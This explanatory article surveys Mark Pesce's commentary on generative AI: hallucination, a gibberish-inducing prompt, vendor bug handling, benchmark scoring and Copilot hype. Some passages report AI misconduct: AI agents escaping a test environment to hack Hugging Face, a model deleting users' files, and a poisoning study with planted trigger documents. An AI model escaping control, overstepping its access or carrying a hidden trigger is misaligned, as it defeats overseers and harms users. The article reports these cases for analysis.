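# Mark Pesce's Register columns on the hype, limits and reliability of generative AI

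## Who Mark Pesce is and where he stands on chatbots

Mark Pesce (born 1962) is an American-Australian writer, engineer and teacher who has written an opinion column for the technology news site The Register since 2014. In the 1990s he co-invented the Virtual Reality Modeling Language (VRML), the first standard for interactive 3D graphics on the web. Since 2023 much of his work has been about generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. His columns on the subject deal with inflated claims, false or broken output, and vendors that release AI models, or products built on them, too soon.

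### Career

Pesce left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1982 without finishing his degree and went to work as an engineer. He says in the *Bio* on his website that he wrote firmware in 1984 for the first version of SecurID, a system that controls who can log in to a network. In 1991 he founded a virtual-reality company whose motion sensor Sega licensed for a headset. In 1994 he developed VRML with Tony Parisi and Gavin Andresen, which let web authors describe a three-dimensional scene as text for a browser to draw.

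He then taught, founding a graduate program in interactive media at the University of Southern California in 1998 and another in Sydney in 2003. He has lived in Australia since. He spent seven years as a judge on the Australian television series *The New Inventors* and has worked as a paid speaker since 2006. He also wrote for *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, and from 2021 for the online edition of the Australian science magazine COSMOS.

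Pesce tends to take up new technology early and with enthusiasm. In 2015 he began working with banks on uses of blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, and he ran a hackathon on it for staff and suppliers of the Australian bank Westpac. In 2018 he tried out a "Professional Attention Token", a blockchain contract through which professionals could sell their services. But he was also worrying about truth well before ChatGPT. In "The Last Days of Reality", a 2017 essay for the literary magazine *Meanjin*, he argued that Facebook's profiling of its users, combined with AI and augmented-reality glasses, would leave nobody able to know what was true.

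### The Register and the column

Mike Magee and John Lettice founded The Register in London in 1994 as an email newsletter, and it became a daily news site in 1998. It covers information technology, largely for people who work in the field, under the slogan "Biting the hand that feeds IT". The available readership figures are old. Auditors counted nearly 9.5 million readers a month in 2013, and Britain and the United States together supplied about three quarters of the page views in 2011.

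The Register's news reports and opinion columns are different kinds of evidence. In January 2018 its reporters broke the story of a design flaw in Intel's processors that forced Microsoft, Apple and the developers of Linux to issue patches. Readers can judge a report like that by whether its facts are right. A columnist argues a case under his own name, chooses his evidence, can draw on his own experience, and has no duty to give a vendor's side equal space. When Pesce writes that a chatbot failed him, he is giving one experienced user's testimony and his view of what it means, not the result of a newsroom investigation.

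Pesce won Best Columnist at Australia's ACS IT Journalism Awards in 2018, 2019 and 2021, and then withdrew from the competition. All three awards predate ChatGPT, so they are evidence of his general standing among other journalists, not of his judgement of chatbots.

Any list of his columns on AI since 2023 is incomplete. Two from 2024 can be identified with some confidence, one on a prompt that broke several models and a follow-up that July. SIGGRAPH Asia's *Mark Pesce*, a speaker biography from 2023, describes the column as monthly, or about a dozen a year, so two columns are a small sample. His general position on chatbots is better documented on his own website, in his publisher's description of his 2023 book and in his essays of 2026, none of which appeared in The Register.

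### How a language model writes an answer

The products Pesce writes about are built on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text. An LLM produces its answer one token at a time, where a token is often a word or part of a word. The text that a user or a program gives the model to answer is the prompt.

The software splits the prompt into tokens. The model then calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually with a little randomness so it doesn't always choose the most likely token, and adds it to the end of the text. The model runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the software picks a special marker that means "finished" or the answer reaches the vendor's length limit.

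In symbols, if the prompt is *p* and the answer consists of the tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *p*) = P(*x*₁ | *p*) × P(*x*₂ | *p*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *p*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier choices. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 6%. About six times in a hundred, the software will pick "Sydney" and the model will continue from there, perhaps with a fluent sentence about the harbour. Nothing in the basic loop looks up the capital of Australia. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. The same process produces hallucinations and true statements, which is why they read alike.

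The loop can also fail by producing runaway output. If the model keeps giving the "finished" marker a very low probability, the software keeps adding tokens, and the user gets meaningless or repeating text instead of a finished answer.

The probabilities come from training. Engineers adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it assigns high probability to the tokens that come next in its training text. People then rate or correct its answers, and further training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. Vendors have since added web search and other checks, which catch some errors, but the model still generates text with the same loop.

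### ChatGPT, Copilot and the 2023 book

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. In February 2023, a college teacher who had already received assignments written with it described it as one of the most sophisticated bots of its kind, trained on a massive amount of writing with substantial human input (*Collections: On ChatGPT*, acoup.blog, 2023). People had to seek out ChatGPT at that stage, but Microsoft then built AI assistants, which it called Copilot, into Windows, Office and its other products. Windows 11 version 23H2, released in 2023, put a Copilot button on the taskbar. That November, Windows Central reported that Microsoft planned to add the same button to Windows 10, and Slashdot carried the story as *Microsoft Plans To Bring Its AI Copilot To 1 Billion Windows 10 Users*.

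Pesce's ninth book, *Getting Started with ChatGPT and AI Chatbots*, came out in December 2023. On his page for the book, he gives the arrival of "Windows Copilot" as his reason for writing it and argues that every computer user now needs to understand how chatbots work and how to use them. He says he wants to show readers how to engage with them "safely and wisely".

His premise about Copilot's reach was right, since Microsoft did put the button in front of an enormous number of people, but far fewer used it. In spring 2025 Slashdot excerpted a report on a slide that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had shown to the company's executives. According to the report, Copilot's consumer version had about 20 million weekly users and had barely grown in a year, while ChatGPT was heading for 400 million. Copilot's total was little more than 1 percent of the roughly 1.5 billion Windows users. The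 case for teaching people about chatbots still holds, because hundreds of millions of people were using one, though most had chosen ChatGPT rather than come across Copilot in the taskbar.

The book is published by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, a British professional body. Most of its fifteen chapters teach techniques such as writing simple prompts, summarising, giving the chatbot a character to play and asking it to reason in steps. The third chapter covers security and privacy, before any of the chapters on prompting. Chapter 6, "Truthiness and Chatbots", is about false answers. Richard Parker, one of the readers whose endorsements BCS prints, writes that it gave insight into how chatbots can sound very confident when they are wrong, and that it stresses fact-checking and the use of human experts. Another endorser, Kym Glover, quotes a privacy rule that nobody should type into a chatbot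 what they would not shout from a rooftop. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so the praise is weak evidence of the book's quality, but the readers' descriptions of the contents match the chapter list.

In 2023 Pesce used chatbots, taught others to use them, and urged care. He wrote on the book's page that few people had mastered the art of "sweet-talking" a chatbot into detailed and accurate answers. That makes users responsible for much of the remedy, which is to learn to ask well and then check the answers. The advice is sensible, but it has a limit that matters for his columns. A skilled user can improve the odds of a good answer and catch many bad ones, but can't repair a model that breaks down on a reasonable prompt, which is the vendor's responsibility.

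### What he thinks now

Pesce has come to think the technology can do much more since then. In 2026 he relaunched his newsletter as The Watershed, named for the moment he thinks AI became "good enough", which he places between mid-November and early December 2025. He writes that people used to ask what AI could do and now ask what it can't.

In *Foundations of Post-Watershed Economics* (2026), Pesce argues that three models released within weeks of one another, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, could work alone for hours, while earlier models managed only minutes. His test for the threshold is whether the value of the work reliably exceeds its full cost. That cost consists of the tokens, the software that directs the model, and the human attention needed to check the result.

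In the last item, Pesce is newly enthusiastic but still worried about reliability, because a model saves no time if checking its answer takes as long as writing one. He concedes that the newer models still hallucinate and lose track of what they are doing, but argues that a person can now give them a brief and leave them to carry it out. He also holds that people and institutions remain accountable when an AI agent moves money or signs a contract.

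Pesce cites a survey of about 6,000 executives, published in February 2026, in which 69% of firms reported using AI but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity. He takes this as a sign that firms have failed to reorganise around the technology, but it could also mean that the benefits were smaller than vendors had promised. The survey came out so soon after the supposed watershed that it can hardly show which reading is right.

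He returned to the subject of trust that June, in *Relative Superintelligence* (2026). It discusses ELIZA, a simple 1966 program that imitated a therapist, and the users who credited it with understanding although they knew it was a program. He argues that chatbots encourage the same mistake, and that people who make it will trust a model on subjects where it "hallucinates freely". His remedy is literacy, meaning knowledge of what the model actually does, which is more or less what the 2023 book was meant to teach. He also raises a problem that the book's advice cannot solve. Borrowing the term "discernment horizon" from the programmer Steve Yegge, he argues that past some level of difficulty a person can no longer tell whether an answer is right. The model worth having is therefore the most capable one whose output its user can still verify. Checking the answer was good advice for a beginner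 with ChatGPT in 2023, but it is much harder to do when the answer is a week's worth of expert work.

He uses these tools heavily himself. In *The Emerging Cognition Surplus*, another essay for the newsletter, he says he is one of the people who run AI agents overnight. He also discloses that he wrote the April paper with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant, and that it drafted the June essay from his notes. He accepts responsibility for any errors in both, so the positions are his, but readers should be careful about relying on the exact wording.

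### His financial interests

Pesce earns money from technology through books, paid talks and consulting. He co-founded Wisely AI with Drew Smith. ADAPT's business directory entry, *Wisely AI*, describes a firm that helps organisations find uses for generative AI, write policies for it, limit its risks and train their staff.

A business like that does better when its customers believe that AI is important and hard to use well, and Pesce argues for both. His warnings partly serve his own interest, because a risky and confusing product gives customers a reason to hire a guide. The same warnings from an OpenAI employee would go against the employee's interest. Pesce's interest matters most for his largest claims, such as the one that every business formed before late 2025 rests on a false assumption about the cost of thinking, because these are forecasts of changes he sells help with.

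It would be unfair to go further than that. The clients named in his *Bio* include banks, an energy company and the World Bank, but no vendor of AI models, so he has no obvious commercial reason to favour or attack Microsoft or OpenAI. He also states his trade openly. The narrower claims in his columns depend much less on his motives, because another user can try to reproduce what he reports with the same prompt and model.

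## A prompt that broke several models, and how vendors responded

In 2024, Pesce wrote a column about a prompt that broke several models. He did not publish the prompt, so readers could not test it. The story comes from second-hand accounts that outline what happened but give little detail: a short summary on a discussion forum, comments by people who had read the column, and the opening lines of a follow-up, which an aggregator copied.

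### The 2024 columns

According to the forum summary, Pesce was an IT consultant building a tool that used an LLM to find similarities for a legal client. One of his prompts reliably made several models produce gibberish. He tried to report the fault, then wrote about the experience in The Register under the headline "I stumbled upon LLM Kryptonite and no one wants to fix it".

If the prompt triggered the fault as reliably as the summary suggests, a vendor's engineers could have reproduced it at will, which is often the hardest part of fixing a fault. Because it affected several models, the cause was probably something they shared, such as similar designs or overlapping training text, rather than one company's mistake. All of this depends on Pesce's account being accurate.

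Pesce's follow-up appeared on 10 July 2024. In its opening lines, copied in Vumetric's *Big Tech's eventual response to my LLM-crasher bug report was dire* (2024), he writes that the first column brought him many times more reader email than the previous decade had. Too many of the writers wanted the prompt so that they could attack models with it. One, whom he describes as very well known in networking, asked for it and promised to pass it on. The emails suggest that Pesce was right to keep the prompt private, although this meant that readers had to take the fault on trust. The headline shows that the vendors did eventually respond, so "No one wants to fix it" was somewhat out of date by July, even if Pesce thought the response was dire.

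Programmers who read the first column disagreed about whether Pesce had found anything. Stachelski shared it on Code Project, a forum for software developers, under the title *An interesting article on the state of LLMs (and reporting bugs)*. One member, raddevus, thought the column described a reproducible bug that makes models babble incessantly, and companies that either did not care or had nobody who understood how serious the bug might be. Another, RainHat, was unimpressed: "If you order a LLM to babble, it will babble."

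RainHat's objection would be decisive if Pesce had asked for nonsense. According to the forum summary, he was building a working tool for a client, which suggests that he hadn't, but only someone who had seen the prompt could judge how reasonable it was. A third member, MikeTheFid, guessed that the software around the model might be at fault, and proposed a second AI to check for garbage in the input or output. jochance replied that this would only give people one more program to trust.

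### Runaway output

A model that starts to produce nonsense tends to continue, because its earlier tokens influence the next one. If a phrase has appeared three times in a row, a fourth becomes likely, and a fifth even more likely. The basic generation loop has no step that deletes a bad token.

In training, the "finished" marker comes after completed answers. A page of nonsense doesn't look like a completed answer, so the marker's probability can stay close to zero.

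A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that probability. Suppose it has the same value *q* at every step. The average answer, if there were no limit, would then be 1/*q* tokens long, and the chance that the model is still writing after *L* tokens is:

P(still writing after *L* tokens) = (1 − *q*)ᴸ

With *q* at 5%, answers average 20 tokens and practically none reaches 4,000. With *q* at 0.01%, about 67% of answers reach 4,000 tokens. In a real model the probability changes at every step, but the effect is similar. If a prompt keeps the marker improbable, the answer will usually run to the limit.

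Runaway answers can be expensive. If a tool expects a 20-token answer and gets one that runs to a 4,000-token limit, the developer pays for 200 times as much output. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, 100,000 normal answers would cost $20 and 100,000 runaway ones $4,000. The total bill would rise by a smaller factor, because vendors also charge for the tokens in the prompt. A developer who knows that the answer should be short can set the limit at 50 tokens, so that the output charge for a runaway answer is only two and a half times the normal one. The tool would still get no usable answer to that prompt.

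Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute made models produce gibberish by planting 250 specially written documents in their training text. The gibberish appeared when a prompt contained a particular phrase, and the same number of documents worked on models of every size they tried. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an explanation of "super weights", a few unusually important numbers inside a model, which says that removing just one can be enough to reduce the model's output to gibberish. Nothing connects either cause to Pesce's prompt, but the poisoning experiment shows that gibberish can be a security problem, since an attacker could use such a phrase to put a service out of action.

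### Reporting a fault to an AI vendor

A business that builds a product on someone else's model can reword a prompt, switch models or filter the output, but only the vendor can fix the underlying fault. The critic's case is therefore that a vendor selling to businesses should give them somewhere to report faults, and should have someone whose job is to reproduce each fault, decide how serious it is and see that it gets fixed. Customers can't easily tell whether gibberish is a harmless nuisance or a sign of something worse, and raddevus complained that the vendors didn't seem able to tell either.

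The vendors have a reasonable case too. A program that generates words by probability will sometimes produce odd ones, and there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Further training may fix the answer to one prompt but worsen the answers to others. Length limits already contain the cost of a runaway answer. And a security team investigating gibberish has less time to deal with intruders stealing customer data.

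Security teams are under real pressure, though the best evidence comes from open-source software projects rather than AI vendors. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) describes a "seemingly unending deluge" of vulnerability reports from people using LLMs to search for flaws. In *death by a thousand slops*, Daniel Stenberg (2025) wrote that only about 5% of the reports sent to his project, curl, in the first half of 2025 were genuine vulnerabilities, and that he was considering whether to stop paying rewards. Much of this came after Pesce's column, so it excuses strict sorting in 2026 more than a poor response in 2024. It also explains why a security team would turn away a report like Pesce's, but not why the vendor would have nobody else to take it.

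Google rejected a bug report in 2026, according to *Training Data Vomit* (2026), an article that an independent security researcher posted on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researcher had reported a fault that made the version of Google's Gemini model built into Google Search output program code, a stranger's personal blog post, and names and email addresses. Google's reviewer closed the report as "Intended Behavior", saying it did not present a clear attack scenario, and warned that pursuing the matter outside the official channel could lead to a ban. The researcher says Google then quietly fixed the fault, and did the same with more than ten other reports.

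This is one person's account, without Google's side, and the reasoning is weak in places. The researcher argues that when a company patches something, it admits that it was a defect. That is fair up to a point, but vendors update their models all the time, and the researcher also says that the behaviour faded gradually, which would fit a general update as well as a targeted repair. The claim that Gemini leaked its training data rests largely on the argument that models do not invent working code, but they do so constantly. Only a match with the original text would confirm a leak.

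The reason given for the rejection shows that a security programme's reviewers ask how an attacker could exploit a fault. Pesce's case involved a consultant whose tool had stopped working, with no attacker, so his report could fail that test even if the vendor could easily reproduce the problem.

OpenAI handled a different fault much better in July 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the company's Thibault Sottiaux, who said it had investigated a handful of reports of its GPT-5.6 model unexpectedly deleting files. This mostly happened when users gave the model full access to their computers without the usual protections. The model would try to change the setting that tells programs where the user's files are, in order to set up a temporary folder, and then delete the user's folder by mistake. The fault clearly mattered even without an attacker, since lost files are much harder to dismiss as odd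 output than a page of gibberish. A handful of reports was enough for OpenAI to find the cause and explain it publicly, so vendors can act on ordinary faults.

### The charge of haste in late 2026

The complaint about fault reports is part of a broader one, that vendors put speed ahead of making their products work. By late 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of the largest vendors, had accepted part of this criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks worse, and that companies must improve their models more slowly.

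He followed this in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced two separate delays that some news reports treated as one. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect the finished model from theft. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. The stated reason, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), was that the classifiers that screen for misuse were not yet good enough for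 more capable models.

The release pause is the better evidence against the charge of haste, because it held back products that customers would have paid for. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

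The training delay is harder to value. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue, though Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders cannot easily check.

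Both delays were about Anthropic's worries over misuse, theft and models that act against their instructions, not the kind of fault Pesce reported. A vendor may hold a model back for those reasons and still release one that breaks down on an ordinary business prompt.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes the charge of haste much more harshly. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The case arose from an attack in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Bonta says OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes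 after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack.

These are allegations about how OpenAI tests models before release. Bonta even says in the complaint that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models and removes them for experiments. At least eight other states had already sued over ChatGPT itself, and those cases are more relevant to the charge that vendors sell products before they are ready. Boone reports that those states allege that ChatGPT has harmed children, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia. OpenAI responded that it had built in protections for children and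 would keep improving the model.

The complaint also contains a strong argument for taking outside reports seriously. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Bonta alleges that the company had ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to publicly disclose serious incidents. It would cover an attack like that one but probably not a consultant's prompt that produces gibberish, so customers who find that kind of fault would still depend on the vendor's willingness to investigate.

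## Inflated claims and false answers

A false answer in good English is much harder for a user to catch than gibberish, which is obviously wrong. A buyer may take months to find out that a product doesn't do what its advertising promised.

### What Pesce has said

Because little of the Register columns is available, this section draws Pesce's views on hallucination and hype mostly from his newsletter, an interview and his broadcasts. In *Windows Copilot Newsletter #3* (October 2023), Pesce recommended another Register column, "by someone strangely familiar", evidently himself, on the "potentially catastrophic security implications" of Windows Copilot. He also told readers in that issue that all AI chatbots tend to make up facts.

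Pesce gave his fullest answer on hallucination in a May 2024 podcast interview, Heavybit's *Ep. #17, How We Gather Our Thoughts with Mark Pesce*. The host, Rachel Chalmers, asked whether he agreed with people who think hallucinations are intrinsic to language models. He said there was a wealth of evidence that they probably are, that ambiguous prompts also cause them, and that nobody knows all the causes. He added that the systems may never become perfect but can still be useful. Chalmers had also credited him with writing that people must stop ignoring hallucinations, but he said that The Verge, a technology news site, had said it and that he had linked to the article because he thought the point very important.

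Pesce advised anyone who can't tell whether an answer is true to find a human expert, or at the very least to put the same question to several models and see if they agree. Asking an expert is the better option. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement proves much less, because models from different vendors learn from much of the same text and can share a mistake. Pesce had just come across a shared fault himself. He says in the same interview that his failing prompt broke every model he tried except Anthropic's Claude, and that Groq, a company that runs other firms' models, had reproduced the problem on all of them.

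Pesce told Chalmers that people who work on a new technology tend towards utopian thinking, and gave virtual reality and the early web as examples. By then he had publicly withdrawn his support for cryptocurrencies. He called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people at any mental task, a "pernicious myth" because nobody has a working definition of intelligence to measure it against.

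Pesce has also argued that a "move fast and break things" mentality won't encourage companies or the public to embrace AI, according to a summary of his views by RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster. In his notes to the podcast episode *Two Futurists Go 'Vibe Forecasting'*, he complains that a surge of "slop", meaning mediocre AI output, is creating more work for people instead of taking their jobs. The episode's stated aim is to cut through both the hype and the scepticism, which fairly describes his usual position.

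Pesce also holds users responsible for AI errors. In May 2025 he discussed lawyers for Anthropic who had blamed the company's own AI for errors in a court filing that they had not checked. He said on *RNZ Nine to Noon*, "You use the tool and you own the output." That standard is right for lawyers, who are paid to check their filings, but it is harder on members of the public who ask a chatbot about a subject because they don't know it.

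### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, helps answer whether false answers are a permanent property of language models or a fault that shrinks as vendors improve them. The paper argues that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable, and that later training fails to remove them because of how the industry scores its tests.

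Their argument about pretraining starts from an easier task than writing, which is to look at a statement and judge whether it is valid. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge of this kind by checking whether the probability it gives a statement is above some threshold. If the model is a bad judge, it must also be a bad writer. Leaving out some correction terms, which are small in the cases that matter here, they prove that:

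error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

A model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess whether a proposed date is right, so it is wrong about half the time. Doubling that error rate gives 100%, which means that nearly every such birthday it writes will be wrong. This is because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Models rarely misspell words, however, because spelling follows patterns.

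The result also implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for his own birthday, but only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

A model could avoid all of this by answering "I don't know", and later training ought to teach it to. But Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine simply marked answers right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. Suppose a model has probability *p* of being right, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and "I don't know" earns 0. The average score for guessing is:

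*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, a guess made with 20% confidence earns 0.2 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns zero. If each wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average. Developers who train their models to do well on tests without penalties are therefore training them to guess when they don't know the answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. With that penalty, guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *t*. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. They want this change in the main tests that vendors compete on, because an extra hallucination test would do little to offset all the others.

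OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plainer version of the argument, shows how much scoring matters by comparing two models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, graders sort the answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and the company ran its models without web browsing. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model is two percentage points more accurate, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

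That is a big improvement, but gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48 of every 100 questions and still got 26 of those 48 wrong. It declined to answer more often, but the answers it did give remained unreliable.

OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain. Pesce had said the year before that they probably are inherent. The two positions are closer than they look, since there will always be questions a model can't answer, but it can decline to answer them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes a middle position, and a negligible rate would be good enough for a buyer. Web search also helps, though Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing, ordinary scoring still favours a guess.

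This argument comes from OpenAI, and blaming the tests spreads the responsibility across everyone who writes or uses them, even though OpenAI itself decides what to reward in training. The paper's case is also mathematical, with no experiment that trains a model under the new scoring to see how much the errors fall. But the incentive it describes is real, and the SimpleQA figures fit it well.

### Error rates in 2026

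Some testers now deduct points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, revised in October 2026, tests how well models recall facts from business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, adding points for right answers, subtracting them for wrong ones and counting refusals as zero. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is unusual because it covers only the questions a model did not get right and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it should have declined.

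The firm's published figures for two leading models make it possible to work out the rest, allowing for rounding:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than any other model on the test, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining. Whether it scores higher than Gemini depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, Claude leads by about nine points. When the penalty for an error is nine times the credit for a right answer, Gemini scores slightly above zero and Claude scores about −130.

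Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 4%. This does not mean that 4% of its answers are wrong. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, so the figure is useful only alongside the share of questions the model gets right.

Models have clearly improved. When the first version of the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were wrong nearly as often as they were right. A year later the best score was 54, on a test the firm had made harder by removing questions that had become too easy. This evidence suggests that false answers are becoming less common quite fast, although one in twenty is still a lot for some uses.

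Vendors' own figures need more caution. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the company changed this to 2% within hours and had restored the 4.2% by the following evening. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said most tests vary by a few percentage points from run to run, and that it had made the corrections to give its best estimate.

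Both sets of numbers show a large improvement on the previous model, so there probably was an improvement, but the exact figures are much less certain. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document has "barely any details" about the test and omits even the number of questions. Without this information, nobody outside the company can tell whether the difference between 2% and 4.2% is meaningful, or compare either figure with the 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

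### Copilot and its advertising

Microsoft advertises Copilot in Windows 11 as "The computer you can talk to." In October 2025 Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, told The Verge that people should be able to talk to a PC, have it understand them and then "have magic happen from that". In *Human-centered AI* (2025), published the same month, Microsoft complained about the noise and hype around AI while calling a new Copilot release "a big step forward".

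The Verge tested the promise that November. For *Talking to Windows' Copilot AI makes a computer feel incompetent*, its reviewer spent a week with Copilot, comparing it with what Microsoft's advertisements show. The reviewer found "an exercise in pure frustration" and a reality "nowhere close to the hype". The reviewer words this as a judgement on AI in general, which one person's week with one feature can't support. But a week's use is a good test of an advertisement, which promises that the product will work for an ordinary person who tries it.

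Programmers have had better results. Pesce told Heavybit that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, might make a programmer twice as productive, "or even 1.2x". For his own legal project he had used ChatGPT to write Python functions. It worked well when he knew exactly what he wanted, but it gave him a bad function when he didn't really understand what he was asking for. He could tell a good function from a bad one because he had been programming for about 45 years, but an office worker who asks Copilot for a spreadsheet formula often can't tell whether it is right.

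In 2024 Pesce and his business partner Drew Smith published a white paper to help organisations decide whether Copilot Pro was worth buying, at what Pesce called "a hefty AUD $45 per month per person". For an employee who costs AUD $50 an hour, the subscription pays for itself if it saves 54 minutes a month. Almost any real benefit would cover the price, but it is hard to know whether there is one after subtracting the time people spend checking and correcting the output.

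### More capability, less benefit

Some of what Pesce said in 2024 about the technology's limits has dated badly. He described language models to Heavybit as "really, really sophisticated search engines", said there was no sign of a path from them to AGI, and expected people to be calling them automations by 2026 or 2027. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Forlini reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that no search engine could solve. The best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, when it launched in March 2026. Astra has since reached 63% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with a more powerful set of tools.

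Pesce's 2026 essays show that he has changed his mind about much of this. His doubts about perfection have held up better than his description of what the models are.

High test scores don't show whether customers benefit, though. Two 2026 studies of programmers show the gap between scores and benefits, and programming is probably where AI helps most. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence against the idea that AI simply floods a company with bad code. But developers who are told to produce more can raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller changes.

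The other study looked at what reaches users. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in software releases, and downloads did not rise to match.

Coding is only part of the work on a release, which could explain a gap of that size. For example, a release might take 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and the rest spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours become 13 and the release takes 77. The team can then put out 30% more releases in the same time. Even if the coding took no time at all, the gain would be only 56%. A vendor's claim about coding speed may be true, but the number of finished products matters much more to the customer.

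### What a buyer can check

The most useful figure is the error rate on the buyer's own task. Public tests can't provide it, and OpenAI says its published scores are the highest at any effort setting and may differ slightly from what most ChatGPT users get. A buyer can measure it by collecting real examples with known answers, running them through the actual product, and counting wrong answers separately from refusals. The sample has to be reasonably large, because even if 100 answers contain no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

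Artificial Analysis runs a legal test of longer pieces of work that has a rule worth copying. Its judges compare each document with the source material and give no credit to any that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

The buyer then needs to know what an error costs. Miller (2026) recalls that Air Canada had to compensate a customer for a false answer from its chatbot, so a company can't count on the customer bearing the loss. Suppose a product gives 10,000 answers a month, 4% of them are wrong, and each error costs $50 on average. The errors cost $20,000 a month. Having a person check every answer at $2 each costs the same, so a full review saves money only when the average error costs more than $50, and that assumes the reviewer catches every error. A company can often do better by reviewing only the answers where a mistake would be expensive.

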